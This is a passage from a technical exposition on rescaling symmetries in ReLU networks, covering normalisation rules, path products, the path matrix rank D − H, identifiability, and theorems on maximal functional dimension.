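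*Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) applies a similar rule from the first layer upwards, but leaves the bias out of the length. This version fails for a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, even if its bias isn't. Otherwise, both versions remove one dimension per neuron. Including the bias puts the n + 1 incoming parameters on a sphere of dimension n, while excluding it puts the n weights on a sphere of dimension n − 1 and leaves the bias free. The title refers to the product of these spheres across the hidden layers, since a torus is a product of circles. The procedure also normalises the last layer as a whole, because multiplying all outputs by the same positive factor doesn't change which class a classifier picks if it chooses the largest output. This removes one more dimension, but only if networks that predict the same classes count as equivalent even when their output values differ.

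*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) scales each neuron's incoming weight vector to unit length and reorders the neurons to match a reference network. The normalization removes the scales exactly, but the available methods for matching neurons give only approximate solutions.

The **equal lengths** rule picks the point of the orbit with the smallest sum of squared weights, the quantity that weight decay, a common training technique, penalises. For one neuron with incoming length A and outgoing length B, rescaling by c turns this sum into c²A² + B²/c². The sum is smallest when the two rescaled lengths are equal, cA = B/c, so c = √(B/A) and the minimum is 2AB, or 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 in the example.

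In a deeper network, one pass is not enough, because balancing one neuron changes the lengths at its neighbours. In a chain with two hidden neurons, no biases and weights (8, 1, 1), balancing the first neuron gives (2.83, 2.83, 1). Balancing the second then gives (2.83, 1.68, 1.68), which puts the first out of balance again. A second cycle gives (2.18, 1.92, 1.92), and further cycles converge to (2, 2, 2). Scaling each neuron to unit incoming length instead gives (1, 1, 8) in one pass.

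Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, prove that these cycles converge if every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. The limit is the only point on the orbit with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it doesn't depend on where on the orbit the procedure starts. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero but some incoming weights are not, shrinking the incoming weights always lowers the sum, but no positive factor makes them zero, so the sum has no minimum on the orbit.

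*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* combines the length rules into one condition for each hidden neuron, A^(1−γ) = B^γ, where A is the incoming length including the bias, B is the outgoing length, and γ is between 0 and 1. The incoming length is one at γ = 0, the outgoing length is one at γ = 1, and the two lengths are equal at γ = 1/2. Rescaling the network to meet the condition takes a single pass at γ = 0 or γ = 1, running from the last hidden layer to the first for γ = 1. Values in between need repeated passes. Convergence has been proved only for γ = 1/2, but in the experiments the procedure always converged within 200 passes. For one network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the sum of squared parameters was 156 at both γ = 0 and γ = 1, and 134 at γ = 1/2. Twenty random rescalings of the same network averaged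 2,769.

### The quotient space

Treating each orbit as a single point removes the scales without the need to choose representatives. These points form the quotient space, or reduced parameter space. Grillo and Montúfar define it by identifying settings that differ by rescaling or reordering. Identifying reordered settings does not change the dimension.

By a standard theorem, such a quotient is a smooth manifold if the group of rescalings acts freely and properly. Acting freely means that only the rescaling with all factors equal to 1 leaves any setting unchanged. Acting properly roughly means that extremely large or small factors can't move a setting in a bounded region to another setting in that region. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) restricts the parameters to a region where both conditions hold. The quotient there has dimension D − H, the dimension of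 the parameter space minus that of the group. A local section is a smooth choice of one representative from each nearby orbit, and each of the three rules above provides one wherever the rule is valid.

The network v·ReLU(wx), whose parameters (w, v) form a plane, is the smallest example of what can go wrong. The rescaling orbits are the separate branches of the hyperbolas wv = constant, the four half-axes and the origin. Every rescaling fixes the origin, so its orbit is a point instead of a curve, and the action isn't free there.

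Even without the origin, the quotient is not a manifold. For every k > 0, the settings (1/k, 1) and (1, 1/k) lie on the same orbit, because rescaling by k takes the first to the second. As k grows, (1/k, 1) approaches (0, 1), while (1, 1/k) approaches (1, 0). These limits lie on different orbits, although both compute the zero function. One sequence of points in the quotient therefore converges to two different limits, which can't happen in a manifold. Removing all settings with w = 0 leaves only one of these limits and makes the quotient smooth. This is why fixing the incoming length at 1 causes no trouble at v = 0.

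Dong and Cheng describe the quotient of the whole parameter space as a stratified space, made of smooth pieces of different dimensions. But their proposition assumes that the action is proper everywhere, and the example shows that it isn't. Their result for regular settings avoids this problem by requiring a proper action only on the regular set. That set also excludes settings with neurons that are copies of each other up to rescaling, where treating reordered settings as the same would fold the quotient onto itself.

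### What depends on the choice

If two normalisations are both valid near a parameter setting, changing from one to the other rescales each neuron by a factor that varies smoothly with the parameters. This change is invertible, so both normalisations leave D − H coordinates and give the same Jacobian rank. However, the distance between two functions' normalised parameters depends on the normalisation. For positive w and v, the function v·ReLU(wx) depends only on the slope p = wv. Fixing w = 1 represents it by the point (1, p), while requiring equal lengths, w = v, represents it by (√p, √p). With w = 1, slopes 0 (included as a limit) and 1 are as far apart as slopes 100 and 101. With equal lengths, slopes 0 and 1 are about 1.41 apart, and slopes 100 and 101 are about 0.07 apart.

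The choice of normalization also changes volumes. If a point is chosen uniformly from those with slopes between 0 and 100, the probability that the slope is below 25 is one quarter with w = 1 and one half with equal lengths. The original parameters don't give a neutral answer either. For a neuron with n incoming weights, a bias and k outgoing weights, converting a small box from scale-and-remainder coordinates to the original ones multiplies its volume by s^(n−k). The integral of this factor over all s > 0 is infinite for every n and k, so the set of parameters that compute any open range of functions has infinite volume.

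The quotient space has no built-in distance, so one has to be added. Miyagawa simply fixes a way of measuring lengths there. Dong and Cheng measure a small move by how much it changes the network's outputs on the training inputs. This measure is the same for every representative of a point in the quotient, but it depends on the training set.

The gradient also depends on the representative. For the training example with input (1, 1) and correct answer 10, the gradient is (12, 12, 12, 48) at (3, 4, 1, 2). At (0.6, 0.8, 0.2, 10), which computes the same function, it is (60, 60, 60, 9.6), because dividing a parameter by five multiplies its derivative by five. One step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.01 from the original weights lowers the output at (1, 1) from 16 to about 11.6. The same step from the normalised weights lowers the total inside ReLU from 1.6 to −0.2, so the output becomes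 zero.

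## Products of weights along paths as coordinates

One can also remove the scales by using quantities that rescaling never changes, instead of picking one setting from each orbit. For the network 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1), these are the products 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 4 = 8 and 2 × 1 = 2. In a deeper network, each quantity is the product of all the weights along a path.

A path starts at an input or a bias and follows connections forward to an output. Its path product is the product of all the parameters on it, including the bias if it starts at one. An output bias is a path by itself. For convenience, we can treat each bias as the weight of a connection from an extra input whose value is always 1, as *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) does. Every parameter is then the weight of exactly one connection. The path vector Φ(θ) is the list of all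 path products at θ.

For example, the network

f(x) = 2·ReLU( 5·ReLU(3x + 1) + 4 )

has two hidden layers with one neuron each and no output bias. It has three paths:

- from the input, with product 3 × 5 × 2 = 30;
- from the bias of the first neuron, with product 1 × 5 × 2 = 10;
- from the bias of the second neuron, with product 4 × 2 = 8.

Rescaling the first neuron by c₁ and the second by c₂ turns the weights 3, 5 and 2 into 3c₁, 5c₂/c₁ and 2/c₂. Their product is still 30, because both factors cancel. The factors cancel in every network, because a path through a hidden neuron contains exactly one of that neuron's incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights.

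The path products also give a simple formula for the output. A ReLU neuron either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero. Call a path active at x if all the hidden neurons on it are on. Then output k of the network is

f_k(x) = Σ Φ_p·x_p, summed over the active paths p that end at output k,

where x_p is the value of the input at which the path starts, or 1 if it starts at a bias. At x = 1 both neurons in the example are on, and the formula gives 30 + 10 + 8 = 48, which agrees with 2 × (5 × 4 + 4). At x = −1 the first neuron is off, so only the path from the second bias is active and the output is 8.

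As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is linear in the path products, although it is a polynomial in the weights. Verbockhaven proves that for any finite set X of inputs, almost every θ has a neighbourhood in which no neuron switches at any of these inputs. For θ′ in that neighbourhood,

f(X; θ′) = C·Φ(θ′),

where the matrix C depends on X and on which neurons are on, but not on θ′.

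### Four weights and four paths

A network usually has far more paths than parameters. The 784–100–10 network has 784 × 100 × 10 = 784,000 paths from its inputs, 1,000 from its hidden biases and 10 from its output biases. That makes 785,010 paths for 79,510 parameters. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 neurons raises the number of parameters to 89,610 and the number of paths to 78,501,010. The path products therefore can't all vary independently.

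Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *G-SGD*, show the dependence in a network with two inputs, one hidden neuron, two outputs and no biases. Let w₁ and w₂ be the incoming weights and w₃ and w₄ the outgoing ones. The four path products are

v₁ = w₁w₃, v₂ = w₁w₄, v₃ = w₂w₃, v₄ = w₂w₄.

Both v₁v₄ and v₂v₃ are equal to w₁w₂w₃w₄, so if v₁ isn't zero,

v₄ = v₂v₃/v₁.

With the weights (2, 3, 5, 7), the products are 10, 14, 15 and 21, and 14 × 15/10 = 21. The other three products, v₁, v₂ and v₃, can take any nonzero values, because the weights w₁ = v₁, w₂ = v₃, w₃ = 1 and w₄ = v₂/v₁ produce them. The four path products therefore have three degrees of freedom, which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons.

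### The path matrix

Logarithms turn products into sums, so they turn the dependence between path products into ordinary linear dependence. For nonzero weights,

log|v₁| = log|w₁| + log|w₃|,

and similarly for the other three. The path matrix B collects the coefficients. It has a row for each path and a column for each parameter, with a 1 where the parameter lies on the path and a 0 elsewhere. For the four-weight network it is:

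| Path product | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the second plus the third minus the first, which is the relation v₄ = v₂v₃/v₁ in logarithms. The first three rows are linearly independent, so the rank is three.

For any network whose parameters are all nonzero, the absolute values of the path products satisfy

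log|Φ(θ)| = B·log|θ|,

with the logarithm taken entry by entry. Rescaling a neuron by c adds log c to the logarithm of each incoming parameter and subtracts log c from the logarithm of each outgoing one. In the four-weight network this is a shift along (1, 1, −1, −1), a vector that B sends to zero. The rescaling direction in the original coordinates is (w₁, w₂, −w₃, −w₄), which changes from point to point. In logarithmic coordinates it is the same everywhere, so the curved orbits become parallel straight lines, or parallel flat spaces of higher dimension when there are more hidden neurons.

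The derivative of the path vector has an equally simple form. If parameter k lies on path p, then Φ_p is θₖ times a product that doesn't involve θₖ, and its derivative with respect to θₖ is Φ_p/θₖ. If the parameter isn't on the path, the derivative is zero. Both cases fit the formula Φ_p·B_pk/θₖ. Written as a matrix,

∂Φ/∂θ = diag(Φ)·B·diag(1/θ),

where diag turns a list into a diagonal matrix. With the weights (2, 3, 5, 7), for example, the row for v₁ is (10/2, 0, 10/5, 0) = (5, 0, 2, 0).

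If no parameter is zero, no path product is zero either, so both diagonal matrices are invertible and don't affect the rank. Hence

rank(∂Φ/∂θ) = rank(B).

The right side doesn't depend on θ, so the path map, which sends θ to Φ(θ), has the same rank at every θ with no zero entries. The network's wiring alone determines this rank. When every parameter equals 1, the Jacobian of the path map is B.

The formula is also a practical way to compute this Jacobian, because B doesn't change during training and so is built only once. In Verbockhaven's experiments, with up to three hidden layers of up to eight neurons, it was faster than differentiating the path products one at a time by backpropagation, the usual method for computing derivatives in a network. For larger networks, memory is the obstacle. The path matrix of the 784–100–10 network has about 62 billion entries, almost all of them zero.

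### Why the rank is D − H

Verbockhaven proves that rank(B) = D − H for a ReLU network on any directed graph without cycles, by induction on the number of hidden neurons. The proof turns the hidden neurons into outputs one at a time. It therefore has to allow outputs with outgoing connections, so that a path can pass through one output and end at another. Every connection must lie on some path. The argument below is a shortened version.

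**If there are no hidden neurons**, every connection ends at an output. For any connection e, take a path whose last step is e. If e is the entire path, its row in B has a single 1, in the column of e. Otherwise, removing e leaves a shorter path that also ends at an output and so has its own row. Subtracting that row from the longer path's row leaves a single 1 in the column of e. The rows therefore span the unit vector of every connection, and the rank is D.

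Suppose the formula holds for networks with H − 1 hidden neurons. Take a network with H hidden neurons and make one of them, u, an output while keeping all its connections. The original paths are still paths, and the only new ones end at u. It remains to show that the rows of these new paths raise the rank by exactly one.

Adding the rows of all paths that end at u raises the rank of the matrix by at most one. Let q and q′ be two such paths, and let r be a route from u to one of the original outputs. Then q followed by r and q′ followed by r are both original paths. Since r contributes the same entries to both of their rows, the difference between these rows equals the difference between the rows of q and q′. So the row of every other path ending at u is the row of q plus a combination of original rows.

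They also raise it by at least one. Take the vector with 1 for each connection into u, −1 for each connection out of u, and 0 for everything else. Each original path either avoids u or enters and leaves it once, so its row is orthogonal to this vector. But q ends at u, so its row has dot product 1 with the vector. The row of q is therefore not a linear combination of the original rows.

After the change, the network has H − 1 hidden neurons and D connections, so its path matrix has rank D − (H − 1). The rank of the original matrix is one less, or D − H.

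In the four-weight network, making the hidden neuron an output adds two paths, each consisting of one incoming weight. Their rows are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding either row to the table raises its rank from three to four.

Verbockhaven's version has one more step. She first deletes the column of one connection leaving u, which doesn't change the rank because that column is the sum of the columns of the connections into u minus the columns of the other connections out of u. She then has to adjust the rows of the paths that crossed the connection. Keeping the column makes this adjustment unnecessary.

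Marcotte and colleagues had already proved the same result by showing that the rank is at most D − H and also at least D − H. As Verbockhaven describes the proof, the upper bound comes from their work on the quantities that training conserves, whose gradients are the rescaling directions up to a factor. The lower bound uses a graph theory theorem by Gleiss, Leydold and Stadler (2003) about circuits, closed routes that follow the arrows of a directed graph.

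Merging all the inputs and outputs of a layered network into a single node turns every path into a circuit through that node. The merged graph has D connections and H + 1 nodes, and one can get from any node to any other by following the arrows. The number of linearly independent circuits in such a graph is the number of connections minus the number of nodes, plus one, which here is D − (H + 1) + 1 = D − H.

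### Basis paths

Since B has rank D − H, one can choose D − H paths whose rows in B are linearly independent. Meng and colleagues call these basis paths. When no weight is zero, every other path product can be obtained by multiplying and dividing the products along the basis paths, as v₄ can be from v₁, v₂ and v₃.

To find basis paths without listing all the paths, they use what they call the skeleton method. It is simplest when all hidden layers have the same width:

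1. Between two hidden layers, select the weight from the first neuron to the first neuron, from the second to the second, and so on.
2. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, select one weight from an input.
3. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, select one weight to an output.
4. The selected weights are the skeleton. The basis paths are all the paths with at most one weight outside it.

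For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, two outputs and no biases has 12 weights, 4 hidden neurons and 16 paths. Its skeleton has 6 weights, which form two separate paths, one through the first neuron of each layer and one through the second. Each of the 6 other weights lies on exactly one basis path, because the skeleton determines the rest of that path in both directions. This gives 2 + 6 = 8 basis paths, which equals the 12 weights minus the 4 hidden neurons.

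The basis paths are independent because each of the six that leave the skeleton contains a weight that is on no other basis path, and the two inside the skeleton share no weights.

The other eight path products follow from these. Write aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼ for the weights from neuron i to neuron j in the three successive layers of weights, so that the skeleton weights have i = j. The path with product a₁₂b₂₁c₁₁ leaves the skeleton twice and is not a basis path. But

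a₁₂b₂₁c₁₁ = (a₁₂b₂₂c₂₂)·(a₂₂b₂₁c₁₁) / (a₂₂b₂₂c₂₂),

and all three products on the right belong to basis paths.

For layers of different widths, Meng and colleagues build the basis layer by layer. They begin with the connections into the first hidden layer, treating each as a short path. At each hidden neuron, they choose one arriving path and one outgoing connection. They extend every arriving path along the chosen connection, and the chosen path along every outgoing connection. If n paths arrive and m connections leave, this produces n + m − 1 longer paths, because the chosen path extended along the chosen connection appears in both groups.

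In the 784–100–10 network, with biases counted as inputs, each hidden neuron has 785 incoming connections and 10 outgoing ones. This gives 785 + 10 − 1 = 794 basis paths, one fewer than the number of connections, so each hidden neuron reduces the dimension by one. The 100 hidden neurons contribute 79,400 basis paths and the output biases add 10, for a total of 79,410, or D − H.

Basis path products determine the weights only once one skeleton weight per hidden neuron has a fixed value. In the four-weight network, if v₁ = 10, v₂ = 14, v₃ = 15 and w₃ is fixed at 5, then w₁ = 10/5 = 2, w₂ = 15/5 = 3 and w₄ = 14/2 = 7. Meng and colleagues use this to run gradient descent on the basis path products and translate each step back into weights. Fixing the skeleton weights is a normalisation like the one that holds one outgoing weight of each neuron constant, except that here the weights also keep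 their signs.

### What path products leave undetermined

Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron doesn't change any path product, because each path through the neuron crosses two reversed weights. The weights (2, 3, 5, 7) and (−2, −3, −5, −7) both give the products 10, 14, 15 and 21, but the two networks compute different functions, because ReLU(−z) is not equal to −ReLU(z) unless z = 0. The path products can't distinguish the two networks because they don't determine when the neuron is on.

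Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, call a parameter setting θ of a layered network admissible if every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and at least one nonzero outgoing weight. They prove that the weight signs are the only extra information needed to identify the orbit of an admissible θ from its path products, so any θ′ with the same path products and the same weight signs is on the same orbit as θ.

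The proof constructs the rescaling factors explicitly. Since θ is admissible, every nonzero parameter lies on a path with a nonzero product, so θ and θ′ have zeros in the same places. Each hidden neuron's factor c is the product of the ratios θₖ/θ′ₖ along a path of nonzero weights from that neuron to an output.

For c to be well defined, it must not depend on the route from the neuron to an output. Any two such routes can be extended back to an input through the same stretch of nonzero weights. Each complete path has the same product at θ as at θ′, so the ratios along it multiply to 1. Since the two paths share the stretch before the neuron, the ratios after the neuron must have the same product on both. The factor c is positive because the weights have the same signs at θ and θ′. The biases need no separate sign condition, since each bias is the start of a path.

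Meng and colleagues show that, when no weight is zero, the signs of just H skeleton weights, one for each hidden neuron, are enough to distinguish orbits with the same path products. These signs have 2ᴴ combinations, so 2ᴴ different orbits share the same path products. Like reordering, this ambiguity is discrete and doesn't change the dimension.

Path products and the signs of the weights may not determine the weights up to rescaling if a hidden neuron's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, because every path through that neuron then has product zero. In the four-weight network, the settings (2, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 0, 0) have the same path products and signs, but no rescaling turns (2, 3) into (1, 5). Similarly, (0, 0, 5, 7) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same path products and signs, but no rescaling turns (5, 7) into (1, 1).

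Meng and colleagues state a theorem that two networks are on the same orbit exactly when their path products agree and the same paths are active at every input. The settings (0, 0, 5, 7) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are a counterexample. They are on different orbits, but in both, all the path products are zero and the neuron is never on, so both compute the zero function. The theorem therefore needs a condition such as admissibility.

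A zero weight can also lower the rank of the path map, but a single zero weight θₖ leaves the rank at D − H if, after removing its connection, every remaining connection still lies on a path and the network still has H hidden neurons. A path through θₖ has product zero, and its only nonzero derivative is with respect to θₖ. The other paths avoid θₖ, so their derivatives are the same as in the smaller network without that connection. The smaller network has D − 1 parameters, so its path map has rank D − 1 − H. The column for θₖ adds one to this rank, giving D − H.

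Marcotte and colleagues prove that the rank does not fall when exactly one weight is zero, if every layer, including the input and output layers, has at least two neurons. In narrower networks it can fall. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of one neuron each, two outputs and no biases has five weights and two hidden neurons, so the rank is normally three. Every path crosses the weight between the hidden neurons. If that weight is zero, changing any other weight leaves all the path products at zero, and the rank falls to one.

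### From path products to functions

The rank of the path map limits the functional dimension. Near almost every θ, the outputs on a finite set X are C·Φ(θ) with a constant matrix C, so by the chain rule

J(X; θ) = C·∂Φ/∂θ.

The rank of a product of matrices is at most the rank of either factor. At settings without zeros, the right factor has rank D − H, so the Jacobian of the outputs has rank at most D − H. This again gives the upper bound on the functional dimension. The bound is attained if, for some X, the matrix C maps every possible nonzero change in the path vector to a nonzero vector.

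Whether such an X exists depends on which combinations of neurons the inputs can switch on. In the network 2·ReLU(5·ReLU(3x + 1) + 4), the inputs −1, 0 and 1 give the outputs 8, 18 and 48. The first output is the path product 8, and the differences between successive outputs are the other two path products, 10 and 30. The functional dimension is therefore three, which equals D − H = 5 − 2.

Changing the second bias from 4 to −4 makes its path product −8, and the second neuron can then be on only when the first is on too. The function is 30x + 10 − 8 where both are on and zero everywhere else, so 10 and −8 affect it only through their sum. Raising the first bias from 1 to 1.1 and lowering the second from −4 to −4.5 replaces 10 − 8 with 11 − 9 and leaves the function unchanged. The path map still has rank three, but the functional dimension is two.

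Stock and Gribonval give a condition that rules this out. They assign each input x a vector of zeros and ones, with one entry for each path from a hidden neuron to the last hidden layer. The entry is 1 if every neuron on the path is on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron in the last hidden layer also counts as a path. If the network has output biases, the vector has an extra entry that is always 1. The condition requires the vectors from all inputs near which no neuron switches on or off to span the whole space of vectors of that length.

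The chain with bias 4 has two routes, "first neuron, second neuron" and "second neuron". The lists that occur are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which span the plane. With bias −4, the lists are (1, 1) and (0, 0), which span only a line.

If the condition holds, there is a finite X for which C sends no nonzero vector to zero. We can build X by picking enough inputs for their lists to span the space, then choosing n₀ + 1 points near each one, where n₀ is the network's input dimension. As long as no neuron switches, each output is a linear function of x plus a constant, so n₀ + 1 suitably placed points determine all its coefficients. The Jacobian of the outputs on X then has the same rank as the path map, and this rank is D − H if no parameter is zero.

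Stock and Gribonval use the condition to prove local identifiability, which means that if θ is admissible, every parameter setting that is close enough to θ and gives the same outputs on X lies on the orbit of θ.

For networks with one hidden layer, the condition holds exactly when no two hidden neurons are twins, meaning that the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of those of the other. An admissible setting without twins has functional dimension D − H, even if some of its parameters are zero. For the 784–100–10 network, constructing X takes at most 785 × 101 = 79,285 inputs, about ten times the minimum of 7,941.

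The absolute value function shows what twins can do. Write it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0,

where the final 0 is the output bias. The two neurons are twins with a negative multiple, and exactly one of them is on at every x other than zero. The lists that occur are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which span two dimensions out of three. Lowering both hidden biases by a small t > 0 and raising the output bias by t gives

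ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(−x − t) + t,

which equals |x| wherever |x| ≥ t and equals t in between. At any fixed x other than zero, the output stays the same as long as t is small enough. The input x = 0 can't belong to X because the derivatives don't exist there. The functional dimension is therefore four, one less than D − H = 7 − 2.

Yet Stock and Gribonval show that anyone who knows the function |x| on the whole line can recover these parameters up to rescaling and reordering. So a parameter setting can be identifiable even when its functional dimension is below D − H.

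The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With two or more outputs, the conclusion still holds when there is a single pair of negative twins, if the outgoing weights of one aren't a multiple of the other's. Shifting the hidden biases then changes the outputs in two different proportions, and no change to the output biases can make up for both.

For deeper networks, having no twins is not enough. The chain with bias −4 has one neuron per layer, so it can't have twins, but its functional dimension is still too low. Stock and Gribonval give an example with two inputs and two hidden layers in which settings arbitrarily close to θ compute the same function as θ but are not on its orbit.

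Their condition also becomes stricter as networks get deeper. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, there are 10,000 routes through both layers and 100 that start in the second, so 10,101 lists must be linearly independent. Their independence makes C injective on a space with 78,501,010 dimensions, one per path, although the path vector can move in only 89,410 independent directions. Stock and Gribonval left open which concrete properties of a deep network's weights guarantee the condition.

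## When parameters minus hidden neurons is the exact dimension

For most deep networks, D − H is so far only an upper bound. Rescaling guarantees H degenerate directions, and the dimension equals D − H only if some parameter setting has no others. One such setting is enough, because the rank of the Jacobian can't drop at nearby settings. In *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, Grigsby and colleagues prove that, for every k, the settings with functional dimension at least k form an open set.

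With one hidden layer, the functional dimension is D − H at any admissible setting without twins. For deeper networks, most authors have proved more than they need, namely that certain functions determine their parameters up to rescaling and reordering. If this holds throughout an open set of settings, the functional dimension must reach D − H somewhere in the set. Otherwise the fibres there would typically have more than H dimensions, and a setting would have close neighbours that compute the same function but lie outside its orbit. This inference can fail at an isolated setting. For example, the network that computes |x| is identifiable, but its functional dimension is one less than D − H.

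### Reading the weights from the bends

Take two inputs and a first hidden layer with outputs h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). Let a neuron in the second hidden layer have the total h₁ + 2h₂ − 2. Its output bends where this total is zero, which happens along three pieces:

- the segment x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 from (0, 1) to (2, 0), where both inputs are positive;
- the horizontal ray x₂ = 1, where x₁ is negative;
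- the vertical ray x₁ = 2, where x₂ is negative.

Together they form a broken line with corners at (0, 1) and (2, 0), where it crosses the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 of the first-layer neurons. A neuron's bent hyperplane is the set of inputs where its total is zero. For a first-layer neuron, this is an ordinary hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. A later neuron's bent hyperplane bends where it crosses that of a neuron in an earlier layer, but the earlier one does not bend there, so the crossing shows which neuron comes first.

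The turns also give the weights. Suppose we know the lines but not the second-layer neuron's parameters, and scale each first-layer neuron's incoming weights to length one, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1). The slanted segment is perpendicular to (1, 2), so the total has gradient λ(1, 2) there, for some unknown λ. Left of x₁ = 0 the broken line is perpendicular to (0, 1), so the gradient is μ(0, 1). Only the first neuron switches at x₁ = 0, so the difference between the gradients, (λ, 2λ − μ), must be a multiple of (1, 0). Therefore μ = 2λ, the difference is λ(1, 0), and the weight from the first neuron is λ. The same calculation at (2, 0) gives 2λ for the other weight, and since the total is zero at (2, 0), the bias is −2λ. Rescaling can change the size of λ, so the lines can't determine it.

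If the broken line never crossed x₁ = 0, there would be no turn from which to read the first weight. Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction therefore needs two conditions:

- **Crossing condition:** the bent hyperplanes of any two neurons in adjacent layers cross. Papers call this the transverse pairwise intersection condition, or TPIC.
- **Linear-region condition:** whenever a neuron switches on or off, the formula for the network's output changes too, so that every bend is visible from outside.

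Under these conditions, the bends determine every hidden layer except the last up to reordering and rescaling. In the last hidden layer, each neuron's sign remains open, because a bend looks the same whichever side of it the neuron is on. Usually the rest of the function settles the sign. Since ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u, turning a neuron around changes the output by a multiple of u, which is normally noticeable. But several such changes can cancel:

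ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

At (1, −2), for example, both sides equal 2. No rescaling or reordering turns one side into the other. This ambiguity is discrete, so it doesn't affect the dimension, and it requires an exact coincidence among the weights.

### From narrowing networks to almost all widths

Phuong and Lampert covered architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it, such as 784–100–10. Their theorem also requires the input and hidden layers to have width at least two. As Grillo and Montúfar point out, it compares generic settings only with each other. These settings lack certain coincidences among the weights and make up almost all of the parameter space. Phuong and Lampert also introduced the notion of a transparent layer, in which every input turns on at least one neuron. If a whole layer is off in some region,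 the output is constant there, so any bends that earlier layers produced in the region disappear.

*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* shows that D − H can be attained when every layer, including the output, is strictly narrower than the one before. Grigsby and colleagues build the network from back to front. Their lemma on encoding a layer shows that a new first layer with n₀ inputs and n₁ neurons adds at most n₀n₁ dimensions. A suitable layer adds exactly that many, because the network's outputs on the two sides of each new neuron's hyperplane determine that neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. For the 784–100–10 network, the output layer has 1,010 dimensions and the hidden layer adds 78,400, for a total of 79,410. The construction needs n₀ > n₁ so that inputs with only positive coordinates can produce every possible list of totals in the new layer.

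*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, by Grigsby and colleagues, considers architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. They add layers at the end of the network and give each new neuron positive weights and a large negative bias, as in h₁ + 2h₂ − 2. The hyperplane of such a neuron meets every ray that starts at the origin and has no negative coordinates. The previous layer maps almost every ray going to infinity in the input space to another such ray, so a sufficiently large negative bias makes the new bent hyperplane cross all those of the previous layer. The theorem requires at least two inputs, although its statement omits this condition. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, and long chains of single neurons are counterexamples.

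Grillo and Montúfar found two weak points in this argument. First, it doesn't appear to guarantee that the crossings are visible in the output. In their example with widths 2–2–2–2, the last layer is off near a crossing of earlier bent hyperplanes, so the output is constant there and the crossing can't be seen in it. Second, even when both of Rolnick and Körding's conditions hold at θ, their reconstruction only rules out other settings that also satisfy them, so a setting that violates the conditions might still compute the same function.

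The restriction to settings that satisfy the conditions affects identifiability but not the dimension. Both conditions still hold after small changes to the weights, so every setting close to θ satisfies them too, and the rank of the Jacobian depends only on settings close to θ. The invisible crossings are a more serious problem, because the reconstruction doesn't apply without the linear-region condition. The 2026 theorem of Grillo and Montúfar avoids both problems, and it covers all the architectures in the 2023 theorem that have at least two inputs.

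| Theorem | Condition on the widths | Parameters unique among |
|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert, 2020 | no layer wider than the one before; input and hidden layers at least 2 | generic settings |
| Grigsby and colleagues, 2023 | no hidden layer narrower than the input; input at least 2 | settings that satisfy both conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar, 2026 | input and hidden layers at least 2 | all settings |

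Before 2026, networks that first widen and then become narrower than the input were an open case. One example is an autoencoder with widths 784–1000–30–1000–784, which compresses an image into 30 numbers and reconstructs it. It has 1,630,814 parameters and 2,030 hidden neurons, so the 2026 theorem gives its largest functional dimension as 1,628,784.

### What the visible bends determine

Grillo and Montúfar prove that the largest functional dimension equals D − H whenever the input and all hidden layers have width at least two. Their proof starts from what can be determined from the function alone. The bent hyperplanes of all hidden neurons cut the input space into regions in which no neuron switches on or off. These regions and the walls between them form a polyhedral complex, a collection of flat-sided pieces that fit together along their faces. Some walls don't show in the output. Suppose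 the output is just ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 2). Above the point (0, 1), the wall x₁ = 0 is visible because the output changes from 2x₂ − 2 to x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 across it. Below that point, the output is zero on both sides. The visible walls make up the breakpoint complex, and the proof labels each one with the change in slope across it, which is 1 on the upper part of x₁ = 0 and √5 on the slanted segment x₁ + 2x₂ = 2.

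At a generic parameter setting, the hyperplanes of one layer never meet in unusual ways or pass through corners made by earlier layers. Products of the weight matrices have the highest possible rank, whichever neurons are off. So exactly two bent hyperplanes meet at any crossing, and a wall can be invisible only if an entire layer is off there.

Four pieces of wall meet at a crossing, and at least three of them are visible if the crossing is visible. When two neurons from different layers cross and all four pieces are visible, the two pieces that form a straight line belong to the earlier neuron. When only three are visible, the earlier neuron's piece is the one that doesn't border a region where the output is constant. At (0, 1), both parts of the broken line border the region where the output is zero, so the remaining piece, on x₁ = 0, must come from the earlier layer.

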